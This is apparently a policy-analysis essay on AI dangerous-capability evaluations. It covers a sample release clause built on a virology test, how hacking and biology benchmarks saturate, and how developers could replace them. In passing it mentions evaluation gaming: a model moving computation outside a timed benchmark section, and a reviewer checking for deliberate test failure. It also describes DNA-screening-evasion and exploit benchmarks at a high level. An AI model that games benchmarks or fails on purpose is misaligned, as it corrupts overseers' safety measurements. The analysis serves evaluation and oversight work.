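> 1. Before we release a model, we will test it on all 322 questions of the Virology Capabilities Test, including those with images. We will repeat the test every six months, and whenever we train a model with four times the effective compute of the last one we tested.
>
> 2. We will test a version without trained refusals or filters. If it refuses more than three questions, we will retrain it and start again. We will count any remaining refusals as wrong answers and publish their number.
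>
> 3. The model will use its highest reasoning setting and have no internet access. We will ask each question 32 times and count the most common answer. Beforehand, we will spend at least two weeks improving our prompts on practice questions that are not in the test. We will also test a copy trained on similar questions, and use the higher of the two scores.
>
> 4. The early-warning threshold is 38 correct answers. If the model reaches it, we will not release the model until we have completed a full evaluation of its biological capabilities. Below it, this test requires no further action.
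>
> 5. The hazardous capability indicator is 72 correct answers. If the model reaches it, we will also treat the model as able to guide a beginner, unless the full evaluation gives strong evidence that it cannot. We will not release its weights. We will offer it as an online service only if, with its safeguards on, it answers no more than eight of 300 restricted biology queries. An outside organisation will choose the queries and keep them private.
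>
> 6. A reviewer who did not train the model will read a random sample of 50 answers with their reasoning, and report how many show signs that the model recognised the test or failed on purpose. If any show deliberate failure, we will not rely on the score to rule out the ability.
>
> 7. On the day of release we will publish the scores with and without safeguards, the testing method and the reviewer's count. If we change this clause, we will publish the old text, the new text and our reason in a public changelog before we test another model.

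## Recognising a test that is saturated or too easy

A clause like the one above works only while the test can tell a weaker model from a stronger one. Cybench could no longer do this by April 2026, when Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general release, largely because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview reports perfect Cybench scores for both that model and Claude Opus 4.6, which was already on general sale. A trigger tied to Cybench would have treated the two models alike, even though Opus 4.6 had turned known Firefox bugs into working attacks only twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview did so in most of its attempts.

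It makes sense to start with the quickest checks, which need only published scores, and end with trials of realistic work, which can take weeks. Scores near the maximum, errors in the answer key and similar scores across models suggest that a test is saturated. Scores above the human baseline and failures at realistic work suggest that it is too easy.

### Scores near the ceiling

Exam designers often use a method called item response theory, which puts the difficulty of the questions and the ability of the people answering them on one scale. In its simplest form, the chance that a model solves a task is:

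P = 1/(1 + exp(−(ability − difficulty)))

Here exp(x) means e, about 2.718, raised to the power x. A model's chance of solving a task depends only on the gap between the model's ability and the task's difficulty. When the two are equal, the model will solve the task half the time.

| Ability minus difficulty | Chance of solving a task | Expected score out of 40 | Gain from one more unit of ability |
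|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 20 | 23 points |
| 1 | 73% | 29 | 15 points |
| 2 | 88% | 35 | 7 points |
| 3 | 95% | 38 | 3 points |
| 4 | 98% | 39 | 1 point |

Suppose two models are one unit apart in ability. On a test that matches the weaker model's ability, they score 50% and 73%. On a test three units easier, they score 95% and 98%, so the difference between their scores shrinks from 23 points to 3 even though their abilities haven't changed.

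A test with 40 tasks can't reliably detect a 3-point difference between two models. If each model gets one attempt per task, the 95% margin of error on the difference is about 8 points on the easy test, and the weaker model will tie with or beat the stronger one about a third of the time. On the test that is well matched to the models' abilities, their scores differ by 23 points. That just exceeds the margin of error of about 21 points, and the weaker model ties or wins only about 2% of the time. The easy test would need about 280 tasks to distinguish the models as reliably as the matched test does with 32.

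A perfect score is even harder to interpret, because the curve never reaches 100%. If a model solves all 35 of the Cybench tasks that Anthropic used, a tester can be 95% confident that it would solve at least 92% of similar tasks. That puts the model's ability at least 2.4 units above the tasks' difficulty, but the true gap could be 3 units or 10.

Real tests mix easy and hard tasks, so they lose their usefulness gradually. The average score can hide a few hard tasks that still separate the models, so it helps to check those tasks separately before calling a test saturated.

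### A ceiling lowered by wrong answer keys

The highest attainable score is often below 100%. If the answer key is wrong for 10% of the questions, somebody who knows every answer will score only about 90%, and a model that scores 88% has almost no room to improve. A tester who fits a curve to the scores can multiply it by 0.9 so that it levels off at 90% instead of 100%.

Anthropic's own Cybench results show how much bad grading can matter. Every score below is the average success rate on a single attempt.

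| Model | November 2025, 39 tasks | February 2026, 37 tasks | April 2026, 35 tasks with corrected grading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 82% | 79% | 89% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Not yet released | 93% | 100% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Not yet released | Not yet released | 100% |

Anthropic originally gave Opus 4.5 a score of 82%. It left out more tasks in later tests because of technical problems and, in February, lack of time. By April it had also found that its grading had marked some successful solutions as wrong, so it published corrected scores for the older models on Zhang and colleagues' tasks. Opus 4.6's last seven points seem to have come partly from these corrections, because dropping two tasks could have raised its score from 93% to about 98% at most, even if it had failed nearly every attempt at both.

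The number of attempts can also cause confusion. In February, Anthropic reported that Opus 4.6 solved an average of 93% of the tasks in a single attempt, and solved every task at least once in 30 attempts. Quoting the 30-attempt figure as the model's score would have made the model look perfect two months before the corrected grading did.

By February, Anthropic was calling Cybench saturated. In April it wrote that the test was "no longer sufficiently informative of current frontier model capabilities", and by June the company had stopped running it.

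Faulty tasks lower the ceiling on scores, just as faulty answers do. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, corrected for this when it compared hacking tests in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). In CyberGym, where a model has to reproduce a known software flaw from a description, about 5% of the descriptions were too vague, so Epoch AI treated 95% as a perfect score and suspected that even this was too high. In ExploitGym, a model has to take full control of a program through a known flaw, but the benchmark's makers estimate that only 60–70% of the flaws allow this. If the ceiling is 65%, a model that scores 60% has achieved 92% of what is possible.

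Bad grading can also make a test too easy. One of Anthropic's biology tests asks a model to design DNA fragments that would get past screening by companies that sell synthetic DNA. Anthropic warned in September 2026 that the automatic grader may accept some designs that wouldn't work and reject designs that would. The company plans to drop the test.

The easiest way to look for errors in the answer key is to collect the questions that all the strongest models get wrong and have experts check them, starting with those where the models agree on a different answer. For a model that scores 90% on the 1,273-question version of WMDP-Bio, there are only about 127 wrong answers to review. If many of the key's answers are wrong, the test is closer to saturation than it looks from the scores.

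### New models that no longer spread out

Models' scores can bunch together well below 100%, which may mean that the highest achievable score on a test is lower than expected. Anthropic's scores on VCT show this pattern.

| Model | Date of system card | VCT score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 47.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 48.3% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 57.4% |
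| Claude Mythos 5 | June 2026 | 56%, or 59% with the updated setup |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | September 2026 | 58%, updated setup |

Scores rose by nine points between February and April but have barely moved since. If Anthropic used all 322 questions, the margin of error on a score of 58% is about five points either way, and it is wider if Anthropic used only the questions with images. The margin on the difference between two models may be smaller, because both answer the same questions, but a one-point difference still means very little.

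The order of the models also depends on how Anthropic runs the test. In September it updated its VCT setup to support the settings that control how much newer models think before answering. Under the old setup, Claude Opus 5 scored 59% and Mythos 5 scored 56%. Under the new one, Opus 5 scored 55% and Mythos 5 scored 59%. Anthropic doesn't consider these differences meaningful, which seems right, but a different model would have exceeded a 57% threshold under each setup.

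Models may get similar scores because they are about equally good, so similar scores don't prove that a test is saturated. Biology experts who had worked with both Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1 rated the newer model as equivalent or slightly worse, so the flat VCT scores may be accurate. SpaceXAI also reported 67.4% for Grok 4.6, which suggests that the test's ceiling is higher than those scores, although SpaceXAI may have used a different mix of questions.

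VCT can therefore probably still measure some improvement, but nobody knows how much. A model that scores 58% could in theory gain 42 more points, though the highest achievable score is presumably below 100% because virologists often disagree about the answers.

Public trackers can be slow to show a plateau or a jump in scores. TakeOverBench's *Biological weapons development* lists Opus 4.5's 48% as its VCT score, with a note that the figure had not been updated in four months. When judging whether a test is saturated, it helps to check the newest system cards as well.

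Claude's score on one of Anthropic's long virology tasks fell between versions, as Grok's ProtocolQA score did, but here the developer could explain why. Mythos Preview scored 0.81 and Mythos 5 scored 0.77, on either side of the 0.80 that Anthropic considers notable. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 explains that Mythos 5 wrote shorter answers and often skipped small steps that earn marks. If a model drops below a threshold that its predecessor crossed, somebody should read its answers before concluding that the new model is safer.

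### Models above the human baseline

A test may still rank models after one of them beats the human experts. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 described VCT as saturated because the model had exceeded the experts' average of 22.1%. Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, say this was probably a mistake, because the best score at the time was only 43.8%. They consider it implausible that more than half the questions were impossible to answer correctly, given how carefully experts had reviewed them. The best score later rose to 58%, which supports their view.

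Anthropic still treats 22.1% as the level at which a VCT score becomes notable, but every Claude model in the table above scored more than twice that. Because every new model now exceeds the threshold, the company can't use it to tell which ones need more protection.

A test can also become too easy when its score has no maximum, as Anthropic's tests of AI research show. One task scores a model on how much it speeds up the training of a language model. Anthropic estimates that a fourfold speed-up would take a human expert four to eight hours. The speed-up was 16.5 times for Opus 4.5, 34 times for Opus 4.6 and 52 times for Mythos Preview. The task can still rank these models, but all three are far beyond the fourfold threshold. Anthropic concluded that its set of research tasks could no longer provide evidence that a model lacked the dangerous ability, and it judged Mythos Preview mainly by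 how well the model did the company's everyday research work.

Very high scores on such tasks also need checking for cheating. In some attempts at the speed-up task, Mythos Preview moved the computation outside the timed part of the program. Anthropic excluded those attempts.

### High scores alongside failure at realistic tasks

The commentator thezvi argues in *Claude Opus 4.6* that if a model aces every test of an ability, its developer should either presume the model has the ability or accept that better tests were needed. Trying the model on realistic work is the best way to find out whether the model has the ability.

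Mythos Preview passed Anthropic's thresholds on VCT and on both long virology tasks. Anthropic then gave twelve biologists with PhD-level training access to the model and 16 hours each to write a full protocol for recovering a virus from synthetic DNA. Graders checked for 18 critical failures, any one of which would ruin the procedure, and found an average of 4.3 per protocol. The best protocol had two. Although the model had passed the automated tests, its help was evidently not enough for any of the biologists to write a protocol that would work.

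This doesn't show that the model is harmless. The protocols were better than those from people with only the internet, and Anthropic still applied its protections against biological weapons. The trial also separated the models better. Groups using Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6 critical failures, although the groups were small.

To test hacking ability, the UK's AI Security Institute built a simulated company network called "Doing Life" with basic defences, such as antivirus software on every machine. By June 2026 no model had completed all 23 steps of the attack, though one had reached step 21. Mythos Preview was among the models that failed, despite its perfect score on Cybench. The network had no human defenders, so a real attack could be harder.

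A harder test can also reveal a dangerous skill that an easier one missed. Anthropic ran three models on CyberGym and on a test that required them to turn crashes in Firefox's JavaScript engine into working attacks, with some of the browser's defences removed.

| Model | CyberGym: reproduce the described flaw | Firefox: build a full working attack |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 78.1% | 8.8% |
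| Claude Mythos Preview | 83.1% | 70.8% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 83.8% | 88.4% |

On CyberGym, Mythos 5 beats Opus 4.8 by less than six points. On the Firefox test it leads by almost 80.

Saturation explains only part of why the models' scores are closer on CyberGym than on Firefox. Using the logistic curve to convert scores to ability gives a gap between the models of about 0.4 units on CyberGym and 4.4 on Firefox. If the two tests measured the same skill, those gaps should be similar. Even if CyberGym's true ceiling were as low as 85%, its gap would be only about 1.8 units.

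More likely, the tests require different skills. CyberGym only requires the model to cause the right crash, while the Firefox test requires it to turn a crash into control of the program. Opus 4.8 often got partway through the Firefox test but rarely finished. CyberGym is therefore too easy to show whether a model can build a complete attack. Even if a developer fixed every vague description in it, CyberGym might still not show the difference between these models.

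### How the named tests have aged

The table shows scores on the six tests in xAI's first draft, from around the time of publication to the newest results in xAI's and Anthropic's cards. The two forms of ProtocolQA have separate rows.

| Test | Early score | Later score | Newest score | Room left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP-Bio | 81.6%, GPT-4, 2024 | 87% and 88%, Grok 4, August 2025 | 90.0%, Grok 4.6, August 2026 | Very little |
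| WMDP-Cyber | 51.8%, GPT-4, 2024 | 79%, Grok 4, August 2025 | 90.1%, Grok 4.6, August 2026 | Very little |
| VCT | 43.8%, o3, 2025 | 47.7%, Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | 58%, Claude Mythos 5.1, September 2026; 67.4%, Grok 4.6, August 2026 | Probably some |
| ProtocolQA, multiple-choice | 57.4%, GPT-4o, 2024 | No score between these | 90.7%, Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | Very little |
| ProtocolQA, open-ended | 54%, human experts | 87.0%, Grok 4.5 | 79.6%, Grok 4.6, August 2026 | Some |
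| BioLP-bench | 17%, GPT-4o, 2024 | 33%, o1 | 44% and 47%, Grok 4, August 2025 | Unknown |
| Cybench | 17.5%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 2024 | 82%, Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | 100%, Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | None |

The testing conditions varied. xAI removed its models' safeguards, while o1 was tested on BioLP-bench with its safeguards on. Anthropic ran its biology tests on several versions of each model, some without safeguards, and usually reported the best result. For ProtocolQA, it gave Opus 4.5 ten worked examples but no search tools. The Cybench scores are for single attempts, on slightly different sets of tasks.

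GPT-4 already scored high on WMDP-Bio, and more than two years of progress has added only about eight points. Scores on WMDP-Cyber rose 38 points over the same period, because GPT-4 started much lower on that test. Scores on the two tests are now almost the same, and neither leaves room for a better model to score much higher.

Opus 4.5 also took three other parts of LAB-Bench. It scored 85.2% on questions about DNA sequences, 75.8% on DNA assembly and 69.2% on interpreting figures, where it could zoom in on parts of the image. Only the score for figures was below the human baseline. By the time of the Mythos Preview card, Anthropic had removed this group of questions from its biological risk tests, along with others that Opus 4.5 had saturated. Some parts of LAB-Bench have become too easy much faster than others, which is another reason to name the part used.

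BioLP-bench is the hardest to judge. Grok 4 scored less than half the available marks, but the Grok 4.6 card has no newer score. Models have improved a lot since Grok 4, so the test may now be saturated.

Scores on Cybench rose from 17.5% to 100% in about 20 months. In *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing the tests* (Constantin, 2026), David Slater of the security firm Armadin says his company's AI agents beat every public hacking benchmark within four weeks. By late 2025 his team considered those tests useless. Armadin sells AI red teaming, so it benefits if people distrust benchmarks, but Anthropic's Cybench scores fit his account. Anyone who names a hacking test should expect to review it within months.

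### Epoch AI's study of biology tests

For an Epoch AI study, Ho and Berg read the most recent model cards of eight developers in June 2025 and sorted each biological test by type. They counted a test as a benchmark if it had closed-ended questions and automatic grading.

Four of the eight developers (xAI, Mistral, Alibaba and DeepSeek) had released no information about whether they had run such tests. Meta said it had tested Llama 4 but gave almost no details. That left three developers with enough information to compare:

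| Developer | Biological tests | Benchmarks among them |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 10 | 4 (40%) |
| OpenAI | 4 | 2 (50%) |
| Google DeepMind | 5 | 4 (80%) |

These percentages are rough, because reclassifying one of its tests would change OpenAI's share by 25 percentage points. Ho and Berg also counted four parts of LAB-Bench as a single test. The counts show what developers reported, not how much each test influenced a release decision.

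They then compared models' scores over time with those of human experts on about ten public biology benchmarks. In early 2023 models were mostly below the experts. By mid-2025 they were clearly above them on most of the tests and close to a perfect score on many. Of the three benchmarks that developers used most often, LAB-Bench and WMDP were largely saturated and VCT was not. (Ho and Berg's closing discussion calls the public tests "essentially entirely saturated", which goes further than their own evidence on VCT.)

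Saturation was especially harmful because developers rarely ran each other's private tests. For example, readers couldn't learn how OpenAI's o4-mini would have done on Anthropic's bioweapons planning trial, and most of the public benchmarks no longer showed useful differences between models.

Ho and Berg concluded that the existing tests didn't provide strong evidence that models could enable amateurs to build biological weapons, but couldn't rule it out either. They therefore thought Anthropic was largely justified in adding protections to Claude Opus 4.

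### The difference that nearly saturated hacking tests hid

A year later, Epoch AI examined a dispute about whether Anthropic had exaggerated the danger of Mythos Preview. Sceptics thought it might have, because OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of hacking benchmarks and had launched without leading to a catastrophe.

Epoch AI found two reasons why Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 appeared to tie. Some testers had used an early version of Mythos Preview, which was about as good as GPT-5.5. Others had used the stronger version that Anthropic gave its partners in April, but many of their tests were close to saturated. On those tests, both models scored so highly that a large difference in ability could produce only a small difference in scores.

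To get around this, Epoch AI combined about fifteen hacking tests into one index. This kind of index uses the scores to estimate each test's difficulty and each model's ability on the same scale. If two models do very well on the easy tests but only one does well on the hard ones, that model gets a higher rating. A simple average would give the easy tests the same weight as the hard ones and bring the two models' scores closer together.

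On the index, the April version of Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% confidence interval 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months). Epoch AI says the index "unambiguously" shows a big jump in the ability to exploit weaknesses. The size of Mythos Preview's lead over GPT-5.5 is less certain because the two intervals overlap slightly.

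ExploitBench, one of the newer tests, shows the lead more directly. It divides an attack on the engine that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser into 16 steps and awards credit for each. In Anthropic's June comparison, Mythos Preview earned credit for 69% of the available steps and GPT-5.5 for 34%.

The index couldn't have detected this difference from saturated tests alone. Much of Mythos Preview's lead came from ExploitBench, ExploitGym and other difficult tests, some of which came out only after people had started arguing about the model. Anthropic has the same problem with its own version of Epoch AI's general index. Most of its benchmarks are below Mythos Preview's level, so the model's rating is uncertain, and a different reasonable choice of benchmarks could change the result.

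Epoch AI's hacking index also mostly measures how well models exploit flaws that testers have already identified. Epoch AI knew of no unsaturated benchmark for finding flaws in source code, so it looked at real vulnerability reports. Across 21 organisations, the number of serious vulnerabilities was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April 2026 and 262% above it in May, after Anthropic had given partners access to Mythos Preview. But Anthropic had also offered up to $100 million in credits for using the model, so the increase may partly reflect more searching. When the developers of curl, which is heavily checked software, tried Mythos Preview, it found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms.

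## What to do when a named test is saturated

If the threshold on a capability test is below the highest attainable score, the best models cross it before they saturate the test, meaning before the test can no longer distinguish between them. Saturation therefore doesn't excuse the developer from taking the action it promised. The developer must still decide how to handle later models, and has five main options.

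| Response | Argument | Objection | How a developer could abuse it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat the threshold as crossed and add safeguards | The developer has lost its evidence that the model is safe | Users pay for the safeguards even if the model is harmless | Stop investigating how dangerous the model is, since the safeguards are on anyway |
| Keep the test for weaker models | A low score is still good evidence that a small model lacks the ability | The strongest models need testing most | Class a strong model as a weak one |
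| Raise the threshold | The old one may have been far below the level of real danger | A saturated test has almost no room for a higher one | Keep setting it just above the latest model's score |
| Replace the test | A harder or more realistic test can separate the models again | Readers can't compare the new scores with the old ones | Choose a test on which the model happens to do badly |
| Drop the test | Running it takes time, and another perfect score is uninformative | Outsiders lose a way to check on the company | Discard the trigger because it fired |

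The last abuse is the most serious, and it is hard to prove because the company can truthfully say the test was saturated. When xAI removed the names of its benchmarks, for example, outsiders couldn't tell whether it was updating an old list or escaping awkward limits. A company can get the same result less visibly by raising a threshold or replacing a test. The best check is whether the company took the promised action before it changed the trigger.

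Keeping a saturated test for weaker models requires deciding which models are weaker. On automated biology tests, Claude Opus 5 did about as well as Claude Mythos 5 and sometimes slightly better. Anthropic still judged Opus 5 less capable, and so skipped expert red teaming and trials with human participants. Part of its evidence was a 24-hour protein-design exercise, in which Mythos 5 delivered all 30 requested designs, while an early version of Opus 5 delivered 17 in one run and none in another. The judgement may well be right, but three runs are weak evidence for skipping the more thorough tests.

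### Anthropic's decision on Claude Opus 4

Anthropic took the first option in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections than any of its earlier models, although it hadn't established that the model needed them. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains the decision. The company's threshold was a written description of a model that could significantly help people with a basic technical background to obtain, produce or deploy weapons of mass destruction. The previous model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had been far enough below this threshold for Anthropic to rule out the need for stronger protections. Opus 4 did clearly better on some of the proxy tests, and some outside red teamers found it different in kind from anything they had tested before. Anthropic could no longer rule out the need, so it applied the protections while it kept investigating.

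The protections included separate AI models that monitor conversations and block a narrow range of information about biological weapons, along with tighter security against theft of the model's weights. Anthropic had begun preparing them after releasing 3.7 Sonnet, before it knew whether the next model would need them. Without that preparation, it would have had to delay the next model or release it with weaker protections.

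In TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Safeguards at Anthropic*, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, said the company wanted to "bias towards caution" if it couldn't rule out that the model would help a novice terrorist. He added, "We're not claiming affirmatively we know for sure this model is risky".

Saturation can justify adding safeguards even though the model may be no more dangerous than before, because the developer has lost evidence about whether it is safe. Let p be the probability that the model is dangerous, H the harm that safeguards would prevent if it is, and C the cost of the safeguards. They are worth adding when p × H is greater than C, or p is greater than C/H. If the harm would be 10,000 times the cost, the developer needs to be more than 99.99% sure that the model is safe to justify leaving them out. A low score on a good test can help provide that confidence,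 and the developer loses that support when the test becomes saturated.

The objection is that nobody knows p or H, so anyone who imagines a large enough catastrophe can use the formula to justify almost any restriction on almost any model. Restrictions also have drawbacks. Anthropic accepted in 2025 that its filters would inevitably block some legitimate requests and require moderately more computing. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) said that Fable 5's safeguards would sometimes catch harmless requests, though they triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. The rate is probably much higher for virologists and security researchers.

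I find this objection convincing against expensive or irreversible actions, such as abandoning a training run, but much weaker against a narrow filter that the developer can improve or remove. Filters can also become less disruptive. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* that Claude Fable 5.2 blocked 55% fewer requests in early tests, and that Anthropic says its safeguards are as strong as the previous model's.

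A temporary precaution can last a long time. Anthropic said in 2025 that it might return Opus 4 to the lighter protections if further testing showed that the model was below the threshold. In July 2026 Anthropic still found it difficult to say with full confidence whether a model had crossed its lower biological threshold, and was still "conservatively" treating its stronger models as if they had. It also said that once the protections are in place, the exact answer matters less and it may discuss the question in less detail. That is a reasonable use of researchers' time, but it gives the company less reason to find out how far past the threshold its models are.

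The next threshold then becomes the important one. *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that Anthropic promised in 2023 to define its fourth safety level by the time it reached the third. Its May 2025 policy didn't publicly define the fourth level, yet the company said it had ruled out Opus 4 needing it. A spokesperson replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and that an October 2024 revision had changed how the levels worked. The revision may have been sensible, but it came before the old promise fell due, and readers could not easily check the company's conclusion about Opus 4.

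In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) makes a similar complaint about Anthropic's higher biological threshold, which concerns novel weapons. He agrees that Mythos 5.2 hasn't crossed it. But the results keep improving a little with each model, and he wants to know what result would have counted as crossing it.

Anthropic hasn't responded the same way in every area when a test became too easy. When its automated AI research tasks became too easy, it didn't treat its AI research threshold as crossed. In July 2026 it concluded that Opus 5 was below the threshold, mainly because staff who had used the model extensively didn't think it was close to replacing them. The difference is arguably justified, since a company can watch its own researchers use a model but can't watch a terrorist try to build a weapon with one. A framework should still specify beforehand whether a threshold is presumed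 crossed when its test stops working. Otherwise the company can choose the more convenient presumption after seeing the scores.

### From Cybench to harder hacking tests

Anthropic's system cards show what happens when a developer keeps replacing its tests. The company had stopped running Cybench by June 2026, and in July it retired CyberGym as saturated too. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April of that year, no public test of turning known software flaws into attacks was hard enough to measure the model. Two new tests, ExploitBench and ExploitGym, appeared within weeks.

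ExploitBench uses 41 flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. The model gets a vulnerable version of V8 and the patch that fixes it, then tries to turn the flaw into a working attack. Programs check each of the 16 steps. They repeat the attack with the computer's memory arranged differently, so a model can't pass by writing in an address that happened to work once.

*ExploitGym* (2026) covers a wider range of software, with 898 flaws in open-source programs, V8 and the Linux kernel. The model has to run code it has no permission to run and use it to read a secret. A second model then judges whether it used the intended flaw or found another way in. Anthropic uses 869 of the cases and has each model judge its own attacks, which seems an unnecessary weakness in a safety test. The time limit also affects how models compare. Mowshowitz points out in *Claude Opus 5* that Opus 5 did almost as well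 as Mythos 5 with two hours per task but fell behind with six.

CyScenarioBench, made by Irregular, tests whether a model can plan and carry out a longer operation. Its scenarios include defensive monitoring and simulated employees, and the model has to recover from its own mistakes. Irregular wrote the scenarios from scratch and keeps them private. Anthropic added the benchmark in July 2026.

The table shows how much room for higher scores remains on the replacement tests and on two of Anthropic's internal tests. Anthropic switched off its safeguards for the system-card scores.

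| Test | What the model has to do | Recent Claude score | Room left |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | Build an attack from a known flaw in V8 | Mythos 5.1: 12.61 of 16 steps on average with encouragement to keep trying; complete attacks in 222 of 410 runs | Some |
| ExploitGym | Build an attack from a known flaw in many kinds of software | Mythos Preview: 157 of 898 within two hours, May 2026 | A lot in May; Mythos 5.1 has since beaten Mythos 5 |
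| CyScenarioBench | Carry out a multi-stage operation | Mythos 5: 47.0% on nine challenges | About half |
| Firefox 147 (internal) | Build an attack from known crashes in Firefox's JavaScript engine | Mythos 5.1: 98.0% | Almost none |
| OSS-Fuzz (internal) | Find a flaw without hints and start turning it into an attack | Mythos 5.1: top grade on 17 of about 830 targets | A great deal |

Some of these tests will soon be saturated. Mythos 5 completed its attack in 132 of the 410 ExploitBench runs, and about three months later Mythos 5.1 did so in 222. At that pace, a model would succeed in all 410 by about March 2027. Progress may slow near the top, but the highest possible score may also be below 100%, as it is on ExploitGym. If only 60–70% of ExploitGym's flaws allow a full attack, Mythos Preview's 157 successes in May were already 25–29% of what was possible.

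ExploitBench is particularly useful for a release trigger because it measures progress in separate steps. Opus 4.8 averaged 5.56 of the 16 steps but completed only two attacks in 410 runs. A developer could base its early-warning threshold on the average number of steps and its hazardous capability indicator on the number of complete attacks. The developer would then see a model approaching the dangerous level before the model could regularly build complete attacks.

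OSS-Fuzz leaves models the most room to improve in its top grades and is the only test in the table that requires the model to find a flaw for itself. Its lower grades are less informative and may already be saturated, since Opus 5, Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1 all found something on 79–80% of the targets. It is also Anthropic's own test, which makes it a poor choice for a commitment that outsiders are supposed to check.

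CyScenarioBench comes closest to a real operation, but nine challenges are too few for a precise threshold. By the formula used earlier for Cybench, the margin of error on Mythos 5's 47.0% could be as much as 33 points either way. Anthropic's September card for Mythos 5.1 did not include the benchmark among its cyber capability tests, although no model in the July results had solved half of the challenges. If a framework had named the benchmark, the company would have needed to give readers a reason other than saturation for leaving it out.

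Some developers try to keep a benchmark useful by replacing its questions without changing its design. This prevents contamination but doesn't make the test harder. SCONE-bench, which Anthropic helped to create, tests whether models can steal simulated money from smart contracts, the programs that manage cryptocurrency. Its updated version uses 12 attacks that people reported after the tested models' training data ended, so the models couldn't have memorised them. Cheng and colleagues report that Mythos Preview still succeeded on all 12.

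### New biology and chemistry tests

ABC-Bench tests whether an AI agent can do practical biology work that requires software. *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) sets out seven design principles for such tests. A benchmark should measure skills that could help an attacker, let the model use tools, cover a range of abilities, and test abilities that together form a path to harm. It should also have objective scoring, run quickly enough to keep up with new models, and include a precisely described human baseline.

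For that baseline, biologists with a PhD or equivalent experience and at least two years of Python programming spent up to five hours on each task, without AI help.

| Task | Experts' average | Best model score |
|---|---|---|
| Design DNA fragments that fit together into a longer sequence | 33% | 100%, Claude Opus 4.6 |
| Write code for a laboratory robot to assemble DNA | 20% | 100%, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview |
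| Design fragments that get past the safety screening of DNA orders | 22% | 78%, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview |

Each of the eight models beat the median expert on every task for which it had a score. The comparison probably overstates the models' advantage, because each task requires code and some of the biologists made programming mistakes. Liu and colleagues also acknowledge that an expert would normally use a dedicated tool to design DNA fragments. Still, the robot task seems to measure a real skill. In a separate laboratory check, OpenAI's o4-mini-high wrote scripts for a real robot while a person passed back any error messages, and all three attempts assembled the DNA correctly.

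ABC-Bench has limited use as a replacement for a saturated test because models had already reached perfect scores on two of its three tasks when the paper came out. Only the screening task leaves much room for scores to improve, and Anthropic plans to drop its version of that task because of doubts about the grading. None of the seven principles concerns how long a benchmark will remain useful, so an eighth could be that the best current model should fail most of the benchmark.

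Refusals are another difficulty. Three of the newest models refused every attempt at the screening task, although its wording was meant to hide the harmful purpose. Opus 4.6's perfect score on fragment design excludes the samples it refused, at least half of the total. A trigger based on ABC-Bench therefore requires testing a version of the model that doesn't refuse. Liu and colleagues describe all three tasks but withhold the prompt for the screening task, so ABC-Bench isn't fully public.

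DualChem, which came out in October 2026, covers chemistry. Scale AI, which supplies training data and tests for AI models, developed it under an agreement with NIST's AI centre. The centre and other government experts helped decide what it should cover. The test has 600 questions on subjects such as synthesis and purification, written so that the same answer could help either a legitimate chemist or an attacker. *Introducing DualChem* (Sehwag, 2026) reports that the models tested averaged about 50% and the best reached about 67%. Scale AI's announcement doesn't mention releasing the questions.

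The announcement also reports that people with bachelor's degrees in chemistry scored about 32% on dual-use chemistry tasks without AI and about 48% with it. These scores still don't show whether anyone could make a weapon.

Models often recognised that a DualChem question was potentially dangerous and answered it anyway. A developer that names DualChem should therefore specify whether its trigger depends on how accurate the answers are or on how often the model answers.

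### A procedure for replacing a named test

No developer discussed here has published a complete procedure for replacing a release trigger. The procedure below combines existing practice with inference, and the second column shows which steps come from each.

| Step | Basis |
|---|---|
| 1. Run the old and new tests together on the new model and several older ones. | Existing practice. When Anthropic changed an automated test of its cyber safeguards in September 2026, it reran the test on three older models as well as the new one. |
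| 2. Publish both sets of scores. | Existing practice. When Anthropic added new measures to a test of RNA design, it kept reporting the old ones and left its thresholds on them. |
| 3. Publish the reason for the change. | METR's template and California's law both require a justification for some changes. Applying this to every replacement is an inference. |
| 4. Keep any safeguards that the old test triggered, for existing models and for new ones at least as capable. | Inference, though Anthropic has kept its 2025 protections on later models that it treats as having the same biological ability. |
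| 5. State in advance the score at which the search for the next replacement begins. | Inference. |

Anthropic's AI research tests show why the first step is useful. On the old version of the training speed-up task, Mythos 5 and Opus 5 achieved similar speed-ups of about 70 and 69 times. On a harder version that starts from already optimised code, Opus 5 achieved 14 times and Mythos 5 only 8. Reporting both results shows readers that the new version separates models that the old one couldn't.

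Running both tests also helps the developer convert its old threshold into a new one. Anthropic's results on the nearly saturated Firefox test and on ExploitBench make a good example:

| Model | Firefox 147: full attacks | ExploitBench: complete attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.8% | 0.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 52.4% | 24% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 88.4% | 32% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 98.0% | 54% |

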